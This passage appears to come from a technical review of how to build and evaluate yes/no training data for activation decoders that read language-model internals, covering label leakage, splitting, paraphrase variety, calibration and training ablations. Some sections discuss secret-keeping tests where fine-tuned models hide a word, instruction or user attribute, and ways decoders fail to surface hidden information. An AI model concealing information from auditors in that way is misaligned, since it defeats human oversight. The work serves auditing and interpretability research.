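"Sleeping", from the example question, is one of the best-known clues. Poliak and colleagues calculated, for each word, what share of the hypotheses containing it had a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

"Sleeping" occurred 108 times, and the share labelled contradiction was 0.88. It was the most frequent of the ten contradiction words listed, which also include "asleep" (0.91) and "sleeps" (0.95). The captions mostly describe people doing things, and the easiest way to contradict such a caption is to say that the person is sleeping. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "dog" followed later in the sentence by "sleeping" as a pattern that gives away the label, with a score of 97.5 percent.

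Those accuracies are for three labels, so they don't translate directly into a score on yes/no questions. The script may have dropped the "possibly true" sentences or counted them as consistent with the caption. Either way, if it sampled SNLI evenly, the answer to a question containing "sleeping" should be "No" at least 88 percent of the time, so the decoder could get the example right without any information about the man inspecting a uniform.

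A hypothesis's length is also a clue to its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were labelled "possibly true", and about half of those with five or fewer were labelled "definitely true". They suspect that the instructions to workers encouraged some of these habits. The instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong clues to the "definitely true" label.

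Models given both sentences also use these clues. Gururangan and colleagues trained three such models on the full data, then split the test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They released the hard test set, which can also be used to test a decoder. If the decoder's accuracy drops sharply there, it has probably been relying on clues in the hypothesis.

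Asking a language model to write new hypotheses may make the problem worse. In the 2024 study, BERT trained on hypotheses from SNLI scored 88 percent on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than on SNLI itself. Newer training methods haven't removed the problem either. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the strongest clues to contradiction.

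Using another dataset is more promising. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on its data, but in the last two of its three rounds, a model that saw both sentences did little better. Today's models are much stronger, but a single vector from the end of a difficult passage may not contain the detail needed to answer the question. A linear probe can't check this, because the label depends on a sentence that the target model hasn't seen. Also testing the decoder with the full sequence of vectors would show how much a single vector leaves out.

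Examples made from templates can still reveal their labels. Poliak and colleagues tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on six of them it did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. One of the six used templates to turn labels into statements such as "Experts were sentient". The model scored 86.6 percent there, against 65.4 percent for the most common label, because it is obvious without any context that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Converted questions can have the same problem. If a script makes the fact "The capital of France is Paris" false by drawing the wrong answer from all the objects in the dataset, it might produce "The capital of France is Mozart", which can be rejected without knowing the capital of France. Wrong answers should be of the same type as the right one, such as another city in this case.

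Another dataset shows that a template can work well. It replaces the pronoun in sentences like "People raise dogs because they are obedient" with either "dogs" or "people". The hypothesis-only model scored 49.95 percent, the same as always choosing the most common label.

Deleting the easy items only partly solves the problem in SNLI, because it can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a clue to those. They suggest balancing the clues across labels instead. For converted data, this could mean using each hypothesis twice. "The man is sleeping" would be paired with the caption about the uniform, where the answer is "No", and with a caption about a man napping on a bench, where the answer is "Yes", so that the hypothesis alone doesn't reveal the answer.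 Finding the second caption takes some work, and a person or a reliable model has to confirm that it fits.

### Wrong answers that are correct

A swapped label is meant to be wrong, but the script doesn't check that it is. If AG News labels a story about a football club's share price "Business" and the script swaps in "Sports", the recorded answer to "Is this article about Sports?" will be "No". Training would then penalise a decoder that detected football in the activation and answered "Yes".

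These false negatives occur specifically when a text has more than one topic, so a decoder trained on many of them will learn to report the main topic and deny the others. That could be a serious fault in an audit, where the content of interest may well be secondary to the main topic.

Drawing wrong names by frequency rather than uniformly makes it more likely that a wrong name also appears in the text. For example, a sentence might have the label "Leeds" but also mention London and Paris. If the script draws uniformly from 1,000 names, it picks London or Paris about 0.2 percent of the time. If it draws by frequency, with London at 10 percent and Paris at 5 percent, it picks one of them about 15 percent of the time. The script should therefore search the text for each wrong name and draw again if it finds it.

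This search has to allow for variants such as "USA" and "United States". Karvonen and colleagues made a short list of these to score answers about their invented people, and a similar list would work here. Rejecting names changes the balance slightly. If London appears in another 10 percent of texts as an unlabelled name, the script can't use it as a wrong answer there, so q falls from 9 to 8 percent and the share of "Yes" rises from 53 to about 56 percent. The final count should come after filtering.

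Checking swapped topic labels requires judgement, so a text search isn't enough. A language model can read each text with its swapped label and flag any label that might also fit, and the script can then discard those items. This will remove some good examples, but with 48,000 examples there are usually enough left. For sentiment and tense, a swap is less likely to produce a correct answer by accident, though a sentence such as "She left because she hates crowds" contains both past and present.

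### Keeping training and test texts apart

One text can produce many examples, with different questions, layers and token positions. To make 48,000 examples from a source with 4,000 statements, about the size of Marks and Tegmark's set of number comparisons, the script must use each statement twelve times. If it makes all the examples before splitting them into training and test sets, most statements will end up in both. The decoder may then recognise a statement and recall its answer.

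The data has to be split into training and test sets before it is converted into questions, and the unit to split by is often larger than a single text. For SNLI, the unit is the caption, since each caption has several hypotheses. For SST-2, it is the original review sentence, because the dataset can contain both a sentence and fragments of it. For the city statements, it is the city, because a decoder that has learned that "Paris is in France" is true can probably guess that "Paris is in Italy" is false.

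Leakage of this kind can also affect training decisions. Karvonen and colleagues chose the learning rate for their Claude decoder partly by its accuracy on the same kind of classification data it was trained on. If the same texts had appeared in both the training and evaluation data, the comparison would have favoured the learning rate at which the decoder memorised them best.

Holding out whole datasets, as Karvonen and colleagues did for their main classification results, avoids most of this, but it doesn't make every test question new. The held-out questions about historical figures, for example, repeat the "male" question from the MD Gender training data. Good results on these questions show that the decoder can apply a familiar question to new names, which requires less generalization than answering a new kind of question.

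### A checklist for conversion

- Group the texts by source sentence, caption or subject, and divide the groups into training and test sets before writing any questions.
- Make the classes equal in datasets with two labels. In datasets with more, take the wrong labels from a shuffled list of the true ones, and keep to labels of the same type.
- Search each text for the swapped name and its variants. For topics, have a model flag swapped labels that might fit, and read at least 100 "No" items by hand.
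- After all filtering, count the "Yes" and "No" answers for each label. Look into any label with 400 or more questions whose share of "Yes" is outside 45 to 55 percent; with fewer questions, chance alone can easily produce such a gap.
- In datasets of sentence pairs, use each second sentence once with each answer, or leave the dataset out.
- Vary the token position, and confirm that the sampled tokens come after the words that decide the answer.
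- Limit the length of a run relative to the text, and record the layer, position and number of vectors for every example so that results can be separated later.
- Train a question-only model from the same base model, and report its accuracy and AUC for each dataset beside the decoder's.
- Test the finished decoder with activations from other texts. If its score on a dataset hardly changes, rebuild that dataset before training again.

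## How question wording and variety affect what is learned

The usual advice is to give a script many wordings for its questions. Barez and colleagues write that after training on a sufficiently diverse collection of questions and answers, a decoder should "ideally" learn which aspects of an activation to attend to. This is an expectation rather than a measured result, and it doesn't specify what should vary. Several kinds of variety are possible, and each removes a different shortcut the decoder could learn. A dataset can contain many paraphrases of one question, questions that point in both directions, several names for each label, or many different tasks.

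### Four kinds of variety

"Is this a negative review?", "Does the writer pan this film?" and "Is this critic unhappy with the film?" are paraphrases with the same answer for every text, so training the decoder on all of them should teach it to respond to the question's meaning. A decoder trained on only one wording can learn to apply a sentiment classifier whenever that exact string appears. It would score well in training, but "Did the writer dislike it?" might not trigger the classifier.

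Polarity is the direction of the question. "Is this a positive review?" and "Is this a negative review?" concern the same property but have opposite answers. If all the training questions use "positive", the decoder can learn to answer "Yes" to praise and "No" to hostility without using the question. It would then answer "No" when an auditor asks whether "contains no wit, only labored gags" is negative. Its accuracy on reversed questions would be close to 0 percent, rather than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

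When a dataset has two opposite labels, as with sentiment and gender, swapping them produces questions about both. True/false labels are not swapped, so the decoder is not trained on "Is this statement false?" unless some paraphrases of "Is this statement true?" are negative. Someone checking a model for lies might well ask the negative version. The decoder may generalize to it from sentiment questions, but this needs testing.

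Asking in both directions is also useful after training, because it separates the evidence in the activation from a general preference for one answer. Let s be the decoder's log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Suppose that e is the evidence for a positive review and b the decoder's general leaning towards "Yes". Then

s₊ = b + e for "Is this positive?"

s₋ = b − e for "Is this negative?"

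and therefore e = (s₊ − s₋)/2. If s₊ is −0.5 and s₋ is −2.5, the decoder answers "No" to both questions, which looks useless. But e is +1, so the activation points towards a positive review, and b is −1.5, the default "No" that affects the Qwen decoders. This only works if the leaning is the same for both questions.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar correction for questions with two options. It asks whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, using both orders of the options, and averages the scores. This cancels a preference for whichever option comes last, but removing a preference for the word "deployment" itself requires a comparison with activations from unrelated text.

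The name of a label can vary too. AG News calls one of its categories "Sci/Tech", and a template could insert that string, "science or technology", or a description such as "new research or gadgets". A decoder that always receives "Sci/Tech" can treat it as an arbitrary code for one group of articles. If a question names London, the decoder can match the word itself, which asking "Does this text mention the British capital?" would prevent. Varying the names should teach the decoder to use what a label means. However, a new name can change the answer, since a biology story fits "Sci/Tech" but not "technology".

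Karvonen and colleagues tried something close to this in a side experiment with sparse-autoencoder features. For a feature that responds to scenes in sports stadiums, they might ask whether it is related to sports, stadiums, libraries or hospitals, so the same vector is paired with one broad correct answer, one narrow correct answer and two wrong ones. Their results were mixed, and they left these questions out of the final mixture. The experiment also introduced a new kind of vector, so it is weak evidence about label names.

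The remaining kind of variety is the number of tasks. A decoder trained only on sentiment questions doesn't have to learn to tell which property a question is about, so it may report sentiment even when asked whether a sentence is in the past tense. Adding tense, topic and entity questions about the same kinds of text means the decoder has to use the question to select the property. Twenty paraphrases of a sentiment question don't have this effect, because they all ask about the same property.

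### What researchers do in practice

Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 20 paraphrases of the question template for each task. With 48,000 examples per dataset, each wording appears about 2,400 times. Because one model wrote them all, the paraphrases may also resemble each other more than they resemble what a person would type.

For the seven held-out datasets, they took 250 examples from each and asked about every example three times, with three randomly sampled wordings. This protects the result from one lucky or unlucky wording. However, the three answers come from the same vector, so they don't amount to three independent results. If whether one answer is correct has correlation ρ with whether another is, then n examples with m wordings each are worth about

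n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With n = 250, m = 3 and, say, ρ = 0.7, the 750 answers are worth about 310, and error bars that ignored this would be about a third too narrow. The wordings for these datasets also came from the same process as the training ones. The test therefore covers new tasks in a familiar style, and covers new styles hardly at all.

Other researchers vary the question only when they use the decoder. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) looks for quirks that fine-tuning has put into a model. It uses ten generic prompts to get the decoder to describe what the activations contain, and merges the answers for five texts at a time, so the language model investigating the quirk receives 250 descriptions. Using several prompts makes the outcome less dependent on any one of them, but the investigating model has to sort good descriptions from bad.

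### What happens when researchers pick the better prompt

Karvonen and colleagues ran secret-keeping tests in which a fine-tuned model hides a word, an instruction or the user's gender. They wrote two prompts by hand for each setting and reported the better one. The prompt for the hidden word was "What is the secret word in this text?"

Choosing the better prompt raises a score in two ways. One is that some wordings really do work better. If the accuracies of different wordings follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the better of two random wordings has an expected accuracy of

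E[max] = μ + σ/√π ≈ μ + 0.56σ

If σ is 10 percentage points, the reported score will be about 5.6 points above that of a typical wording. The score is a fair measure of the chosen prompt, but it is higher than a user should expect from a first attempt.

A prompt can also score higher by luck. Suppose both prompts have a true accuracy of 20 percent and are tested on 100 items. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so reporting the higher one would add about 2.3 points on average if the two errors were independent. Karvonen and colleagues avoid most of this by choosing the prompt on a separate set of validation prompts. If the validation and test prompts went to the same fine-tuned models, the chosen prompt could still suit those models' particular secrets.

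A gain of 5.6 points would matter in some of their comparisons and not in others. Their decoder found the hidden instruction 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the best earlier method based on a model's internals, but on hidden words it scored 21 percent against 4 percent. The earlier methods were also tuned by hand for each task, so prompt selection didn't clearly favour the decoder. Prompt selection matters more in an audit of an unfamiliar model, where nobody has validation answers to help choose a prompt. Their test on models with harmful fine-tuning is closer to that situation, because they used a single open-ended prompt and didn't revise it.

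### Changing the question after training

No published experiment appears to vary the number or choice of question wordings used to train an activation decoder. The ablations by Karvonen and colleagues instead change which tasks are in the training mixture. There is evidence, however, that trained decoders are sensitive to wording. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that the choice of prompt can heavily influence the output, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that phrasing affects several of its metrics, with a smaller effect on AUC than on accuracy.

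Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives the clearest example. Qwen3-8B receives a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model usually recommends walking. Jo took activations from 16 such responses, starting at the words that recommend walking, so the answer was in the text that produced the vectors. The decoder was the one Karvonen and colleagues had released. With the activations fixed, only the question changed:

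| Question to the decoder | Correct out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

The answer to a closed question is easier to guess, so Jo also tried the question on activations from unrelated prompts about subjects such as philosophy and recipes. The decoder answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases, so a bias towards "walk" can't explain the 11 correct answers. The difference between 2 and 7 could be chance with so few items, and the study covers one model and one dilemma. Jo suggests that the closed question is close to the decoder's training data and the open one is unlike it. This would fit the converted examples, which are all yes/no questions, but the experiment doesn't test it. Whether or not this explanation is right, Jo recommends that researchers check that the same wording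 works on a case where the answer is known before concluding from a negative answer that the information is absent.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found a similar gap on a much larger scale. They used 6,000 samples for each of four decoders, with target models that each hid one of 20 words. In one condition, the decoder wrote its answer freely. In another, they asked the same question but took as the answer whichever of the 20 words the decoder gave the highest probability. This raised accuracy from 41 to 65 percent for the Qwen3-8B decoder and from 22 to 59 percent for the Gemma-2-9B decoder.

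Guessing among 20 words would be right 5 percent of the time, so it can't account for a gain of this size. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 candidates. The decoder wrote words like "secret" or "password", often copied from the question it was asked. In these cases, scoring the candidates found the hidden word 32 to 48 percent of the time, so the vector had supplied useful information that the free answer didn't express. Torrielli and colleagues conclude that generic words take probability away from the right one.

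Yes/no questions made from labelled data always supply the label, so the decoder practises confirming "Sports" but never has to produce the word. More paraphrases of these questions can't fill that gap. An open template such as "What is this article about?", with the answer "Sports", would give the decoder practice producing the label without needing new labels. The system-prompt questions already require written answers, but they train the decoder to answer in a different style. Karvonen and colleagues note that their decoder tended to reply in conversational sentences when a test expected a short phrase, and they used GPT-4.1 to extract the phrase.

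Some blind spots come from the activations a decoder is trained on rather than from the questions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* keeps the training data the same for every decoder and changes only the model that supplies the activations. The researchers fine-tuned models to hide a word such as "leaf" and trained decoders on their activations. In the clearest condition, a decoder trained on the unmodified model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Decoders trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word named it only 35 percent of the time. One possible reason is that a signal present in every training example doesn't help predict any answer, so the decoder learns to ignore it. A decoder could learn to ignore a fixed question for the same reason, but paraphrasing the question wouldn't correct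 for a constant signal in the activations.

### Older evidence from models that read text

Researchers have tested how the number of templates affects models that receive the text itself. Most of this work was done from 2021 to 2023 on models much weaker than today's. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a model called FLAN on many datasets rewritten as instructions. They compared one, four and ten templates per dataset and found little difference in performance on unseen tasks. Adding more groups of tasks helped more.

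Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got a more favourable result for templates in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, which introduced the model T0. Using an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one raised the median score on 8 of 11 test datasets and reduced the spread between wordings on 7. FLAN was more than ten times as large as T0, which may explain why it needed fewer paraphrases. T0's prompts also came from many contributors, so they may have differed more from each other.

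*Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* found a small gain from averaging predictions over several descriptions of a label. Its collection of yes/no label descriptions resembles converted data most closely, but the averaging happened at test time, so the result doesn't show how many descriptions the model needed in training.

These results may carry over in part. The decoder is a language model that receives the question as ordinary text, so it can already recognise that "pan" and "dislike" are related. Before training, however, it lacks a reliable connection between the words of a question and an injected vector. Training has to build that connection, which could become tied to the particular wordings used. Karvonen and colleagues' decoders are therefore at a disadvantage compared with FLAN, which could already handle both the question and the text.

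*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that good scores show a model understands the question. Webson and Pavlick trained models on a small number of entailment examples with more than 30 templates, some sensible, some irrelevant and some misleading, such as one asking whether the text was sports news. Models often learned about as fast from the bad templates as from the good ones. The choice of answer words mattered much more, and reversing "yes" and "no" slowed learning considerably.

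This problem should carry over to any converted dataset with a fixed question, because the decoder can learn to say Yes to true statements without using the question. It should matter less when the script swaps different labels into the question, since the decoder then needs to read the label. But the decoder could still ignore the rest of the question and give the same answer to "Is this article about Sports?" and "Does this article avoid the subject of Sports?"

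For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) collected 319 instructions written by people who work in the field and gave them to models trained on other wordings. Accuracy consistently fell on the new wordings, sometimes by a lot. Given Jo's results, the same probably applies to decoders, which suggests that held-out paraphrases should come from someone who didn't write the training set.

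Newer text models still show these effects. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025), which tests models on medical guidelines, reports large differences between templates for the same type of question. Every model was least accurate, at 14 to 57 percent, on a question about when a child with a given condition should return for follow-up. On one of the templates about symptoms, accuracy was 50 to 90 percent. Those two templates also differ in medical content, so only the differences within a question type can show the effect of wording. The researchers recommend several templates per type, which is sensible for decoders too, but their models received readable text and had no special training on the templates.

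### Wording in the text that the target model reads

Wording can also change the activations themselves. Contrast-consistent search is a method for finding a probe for truth without any labels. It completes each question once with "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from assigning one half to both. The hope was that truth would be the property that best satisfied these two conditions.

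Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that many properties other than truth also satisfy the consistency condition used to train the probe. When they added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each question, the probe often sorted the questions by the added word instead of the right answer. They also tried more natural changes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as introducing a professor with expertise in the subject. The probe's accuracy depended on which version they used.

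The failure doesn't carry over directly to converted data. The decoder is trained with labels, so a random "banana" can't lower the loss. And changing "Is this true?" to "Is this correct?" affects only the decoder's prompt, while Farquhar and colleagues changed what the target model processed. But converted datasets also include wording that the target model processes. In the MD Gender example of Karvonen and colleagues, the text ends with "This text is about Max Landis." If every text in that dataset ends with this kind of sentence, the decoder may learn to find gender only in activations that follow it. Varying the questions would not reveal this, so researchers would have to move the same biography into a news story or a chat message and test again.

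### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. It would train decoders with 1, 5, 20 or 100 paraphrases per task, crossed with 2 or 12 tasks, for eight conditions of 96,000 examples each. At the training speed of Karvonen and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, a run should take about an hour, and three runs of every condition about a day in total. In the conditions with one paraphrase per task, each run should use a different paraphrase, because the result could depend heavily on which one is chosen.

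The two-task condition could combine true/false statements with sentiment. The truth questions would all ask whether a statement is true, while the sentiment questions would ask either whether a text is positive or whether it is negative. The twelve-task condition would keep these two tasks and add ten more, half of them with questions in only one direction. Each example should use a different text so that repetition doesn't differ between conditions. This requires generating new statements from templates, because the existing true/false sets are too small. The two original tasks would get 48,000 examples each in the two-task condition but only 8,000 each in the twelve-task condition, so an extra run with two tasks and 8,000 examples each would show the effect of the amount of data alone.

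The tests would use 25 unseen, human-written wordings per task, reversed truth questions, and four unseen tasks. The researchers should report the average and spread across wordings, not just the best one. They should also train a second set of models on the same questions, with the original text in place of the activations, to check whether the older results on text are a good guide to results on activations.

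| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Scores on unseen wordings level off by 20 paraphrases | Current practice is sufficient for this purpose |
| One paraphrase does as well as 100 | The decoder's existing language ability handles rewording, and effort should go into tasks and label names |
| More paraphrases help on unseen wordings but not on unseen tasks | Paraphrases make familiar questions more reliable without teaching the decoder to answer new ones |
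| Paraphrases help with 2 tasks but not with 12 | Having to tell many tasks apart already makes the decoder use the question |
| Reversed truth questions score far below 50 percent in every condition | The decoder ignores the question's direction, and the training data needs both |
| Reversed truth questions succeed only with 12 tasks | Practice with direction on other tasks transfers to truth |
| More paraphrases lower the scores on every test | With the total fixed, the decoder gets too few examples of each wording |
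| The models given text cope with new wordings but the decoders don't | The weak point is the connection between the question and the vector, so evidence from text models is a poor guide |

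## Measuring what the converted data adds

Any comparison between training sets, including the one proposed above, depends on how researchers score the answers. Accuracy is the obvious score for yes/no questions, but a decoder that ranks a set of texts well can still be only 50 percent accurate.

### Accuracy and AUC

This happened in the flattery test from *Building Better Activation Oracles*, where the original decoder had an accuracy of 50 percent but an AUC of 0.83. To see how both are possible, suppose a decoder answers one question about eight texts, and the correct answer is "Yes" for four of them. The yes-score is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so the decoder answers "Yes" only when the score is above zero.

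| Yes-score | Probability of "Yes" | Decoder's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 40% | No | Yes |
| −0.9 | 29% | No | Yes |
| −1.1 | 25% | No | No |
| −1.3 | 21% | No | Yes |
| −1.8 | 14% | No | No |
| −2.2 | 10% | No | Yes |
| −2.6 | 7% | No | No |
| −3.0 | 5% | No | No |

All eight scores are negative, so the decoder always answers "No" and gets four right. Pairing each "Yes" text with each "No" text gives 16 pairs. The "Yes" text has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −1.5 would raise the accuracy to six out of eight without further training.

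But finding that cut-off usually takes labelled examples. An auditor with one new question and no labels just types the question and reads the answer, and accuracy measures how often that answer is right. AUC measures how well the decoder could do with a well-chosen cut-off, so both numbers are worth reporting.

AUC can also mislead when researchers pool the scores from different questions. Suppose one wording gives a score of −1 to a "Yes" text and −3 to a "No" text, while another wording gives +2 and 0. Each wording separates its texts perfectly, but the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the "No" text at 0 outranks the "Yes" text at −1. Pooling can also inflate the result. If the answer to questions that mention London is usually "Yes", a decoder that ignores the activations can raise its pooled AUC by scoring those questions above the others. Computing the AUC separately for each question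 and then averaging avoids both errors.

### Calibration

An auditor also needs to know how far to trust a single answer. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting such a score in their hidden-word test:

- The probability of the answer word when the decoder writes freely.
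- Agreement, meaning the share of 20 randomly sampled answers that give the most common word.
- A written number from 0 to 100, which the decoder gives when asked how confident it is.
- The probability that the decoder assigns to the label "very high" when it has to choose among five levels of confidence.
- Forced choice, which scores each of the 20 candidate words and takes the winner's share of the probability.

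They used the released decoders for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, a community-trained decoder for Gemma-3-27B, and one they trained themselves for Qwen3.6-27B. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE, or expected calibration error, of 0. In the table, AUC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Each cell gives the ECE first and then the AUC.

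| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Written number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| "Very high" label | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
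| Forced choice | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

The written number is not a usable measure of confidence. The Gemma-2-9B decoder wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 21.7 percent of the time, which accounts for its ECE of 0.783. On Qwen3.6-27B, wrong answers came with higher numbers on average than right ones. When the decoder was asked the same question with labels, the label probabilities did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. As with the default "No", the probabilities contain information that is missing from the written answer.

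A low ECE isn't enough either. The answer probability on Gemma-2-9B has the lowest ECE in the table, 0.037, but one of the weaker AUCs. A decoder that always reported 22 percent confidence would have an ECE near zero on that task, but it wouldn't help an auditor choose which answers to believe.

Forced choice had the best AUC on every decoder. When Torrielli and colleagues kept only the more confident half of its answers, at least nine in ten were right. But forced choice needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal won't have. Without a list, agreement is the safest of the five methods. *Building Better Activation Oracles* used agreement as a filter, which raised accuracy on hidden words from 47 to 94 percent but discarded about four-fifths of the items.

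A yes/no question is a forced choice between two candidates, so these results are encouraging for converted data. But the study covers only hidden words, and the Qwen decoders' preference for "No" shows that a forced choice can be badly biased towards one answer. Labelled data can correct this bias, within limits. On Qwen3-8B, fitting a logistic curve to the answer probabilities cut the ECE from 0.258 to 0.018 when the fitting and test samples shared the same hidden words. When the test words were new, the ECE fell only from 0.172 to 0.128. A correction fitted on film reviews could similarly fail on news stories, so researchers should test it on a dataset not used for fitting.

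### The held-out classification test

The most direct test of converted data is whether the decoder can answer questions from labelled datasets it hasn't trained on. Karvonen and colleagues tested each decoder on 250 examples from each of seven held-out datasets, with three answers per example, for a total of 5,250 answers. The decoder received one vector per example, from the token just before the end-of-text marker. The full decoders did better than decoders trained only on system-prompt questions, as Karvonen and colleagues expected, because those questions include no classification.

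With 250 examples, the score for any one dataset is fairly uncertain. At an accuracy of 80 percent, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 points either way. With three wordings and the correlation of 0.7 assumed earlier, the margin shrinks only to 4.4 points.

Comparisons between two decoders can be more precise because both answer the same examples. Suppose decoder A is right and B wrong on 25 of the 250 examples, and B is right and A wrong on 15. A leads by 4 points with a margin of about 4.9 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Ignoring the pairing would give a margin of about 7 points. If the same pattern held across all 1,750 examples, the margin would be 1.9 points and the lead would be clear.

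That narrower margin applies to these seven datasets, and we can infer little from it about accuracy on an eighth. If true accuracy varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 10 points, seven datasets let us estimate the average over all such datasets only to within about 9 points. Improving that estimate would require more datasets rather than more headlines.

The seven also include four close relatives of the training data. The three headline datasets ask whether a text is about Trump, Obama or China, which is similar to asking whether it mentions London. The question about historical figures repeats one from MD Gender. Singular/plural, like tense, is a matter of grammar. Language identification and news topics are the most distant tests. If a decoder scored 90 percent on the four close relatives and 65 percent on the other three, its average would be 79 percent, which would look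 like solid generalization. Separate averages for the two groups would be more informative than one overall figure.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better reading of activations. A decoder trained only on system-prompt questions has learned to reply in sentences, and it may lean heavily towards one answer when asked a yes/no question. Its accuracy would then be near 50 percent however well it ranked the texts, and converted examples would raise that accuracy just by teaching it where to put the cut-off. The same bias could explain why the untrained copies scored near chance. Comparing the decoders' AUCs before and after classification training would separate the two explanations. If the AUC were already high before that training, most of the gain would come from learning how to answer rather than from reading activations better.

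Good classification scores are also a weak predictor of performance on harder tasks. Classification accuracy held up at layers the decoders had never trained on, a third and two-thirds of the way through the target model. It was about as good at 75 percent depth as at 50, but scores on all three secret-keeping tests were lower at 75 percent. Someone who chose a layer by its classification score could easily choose one that works badly in an audit.

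Giving a decoder only a single vector may make it look worse than it is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested the original decoder with questions about points where Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The decoder's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last vector, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Classification probably suffers less from the single vector, since a late vector often carries the topic or tone of a short text, but researchers could easily test it with both one vector and many.

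### Adding the training tasks one at a time

To find out what each kind of training data contributes, Karvonen and colleagues trained decoders on progressively larger mixtures. They also ran a comparison on Qwen3-8B with the number of examples fixed at 400,000. The table's figures for the reduced mixture are based on the assumption that it kept the full mixture's proportions.

| Mixture | System-prompt questions | Converted examples | Context prediction | Total |
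|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System-prompt only | 64,000 | 0 | 0 | 64,000 |
| With classification | 64,000 | 336,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Full | 64,000 | 336,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reduced full (Qwen3-8B) | about 26,000 | about 134,000 | about 240,000 | 400,000 |

They tested the first four mixtures on twelve combinations of a model and a task, including held-out classification, secret-keeping and facts about invented people. The full mixture scored best in ten of the twelve, and in the other two it was within the margin of error of the best. If the three trained mixtures were equally good, each would come first about four times. The twelve results come from only four target models, so they aren't fully independent, but a lead this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

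It is harder to measure how much the converted examples add, because the effect varies by model. On Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, decoders trained only on system-prompt questions already came within one standard error of the best earlier methods based on a model's internals on all three secret-keeping tests, which left less room for converted data to help. On Qwen3-8B, the same training worked poorly, and Karvonen and colleagues report large gains from adding classification and "especially" context prediction. On Claude Haiku 3.5, decoders trained on the different mixtures all scored within error of each other on the facts about invented people.

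Even where scores rose at the classification step, any of three simultaneous changes could explain the improvement. The number of examples grew from 64,000 to 400,000, which at the batch size of 16 used for the smaller models means 25,000 weight updates in one pass instead of 4,000. The training data also added seven new tasks and a new answer format for the decoder. Finally, the target model's input changed from chat messages with instructions to reviews and news sentences.

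The choice of learning rate is another possible explanation. Karvonen and colleagues tried six learning rates on Gemma-2-9B. The full mixture gave stable scores at every rate except the highest. When trained on system-prompt questions alone, the decoder scored 91 percent on guessing the user's gender at the best rate and only 65 percent at the second-best. They then used one rate for all mixtures, so a gap between two mixtures may partly reflect how well that rate suits the smaller one. If added data made training less sensitive to the learning rate, that would still be a practical advantage, but it would not mean the decoder had learned to read more from an activation.

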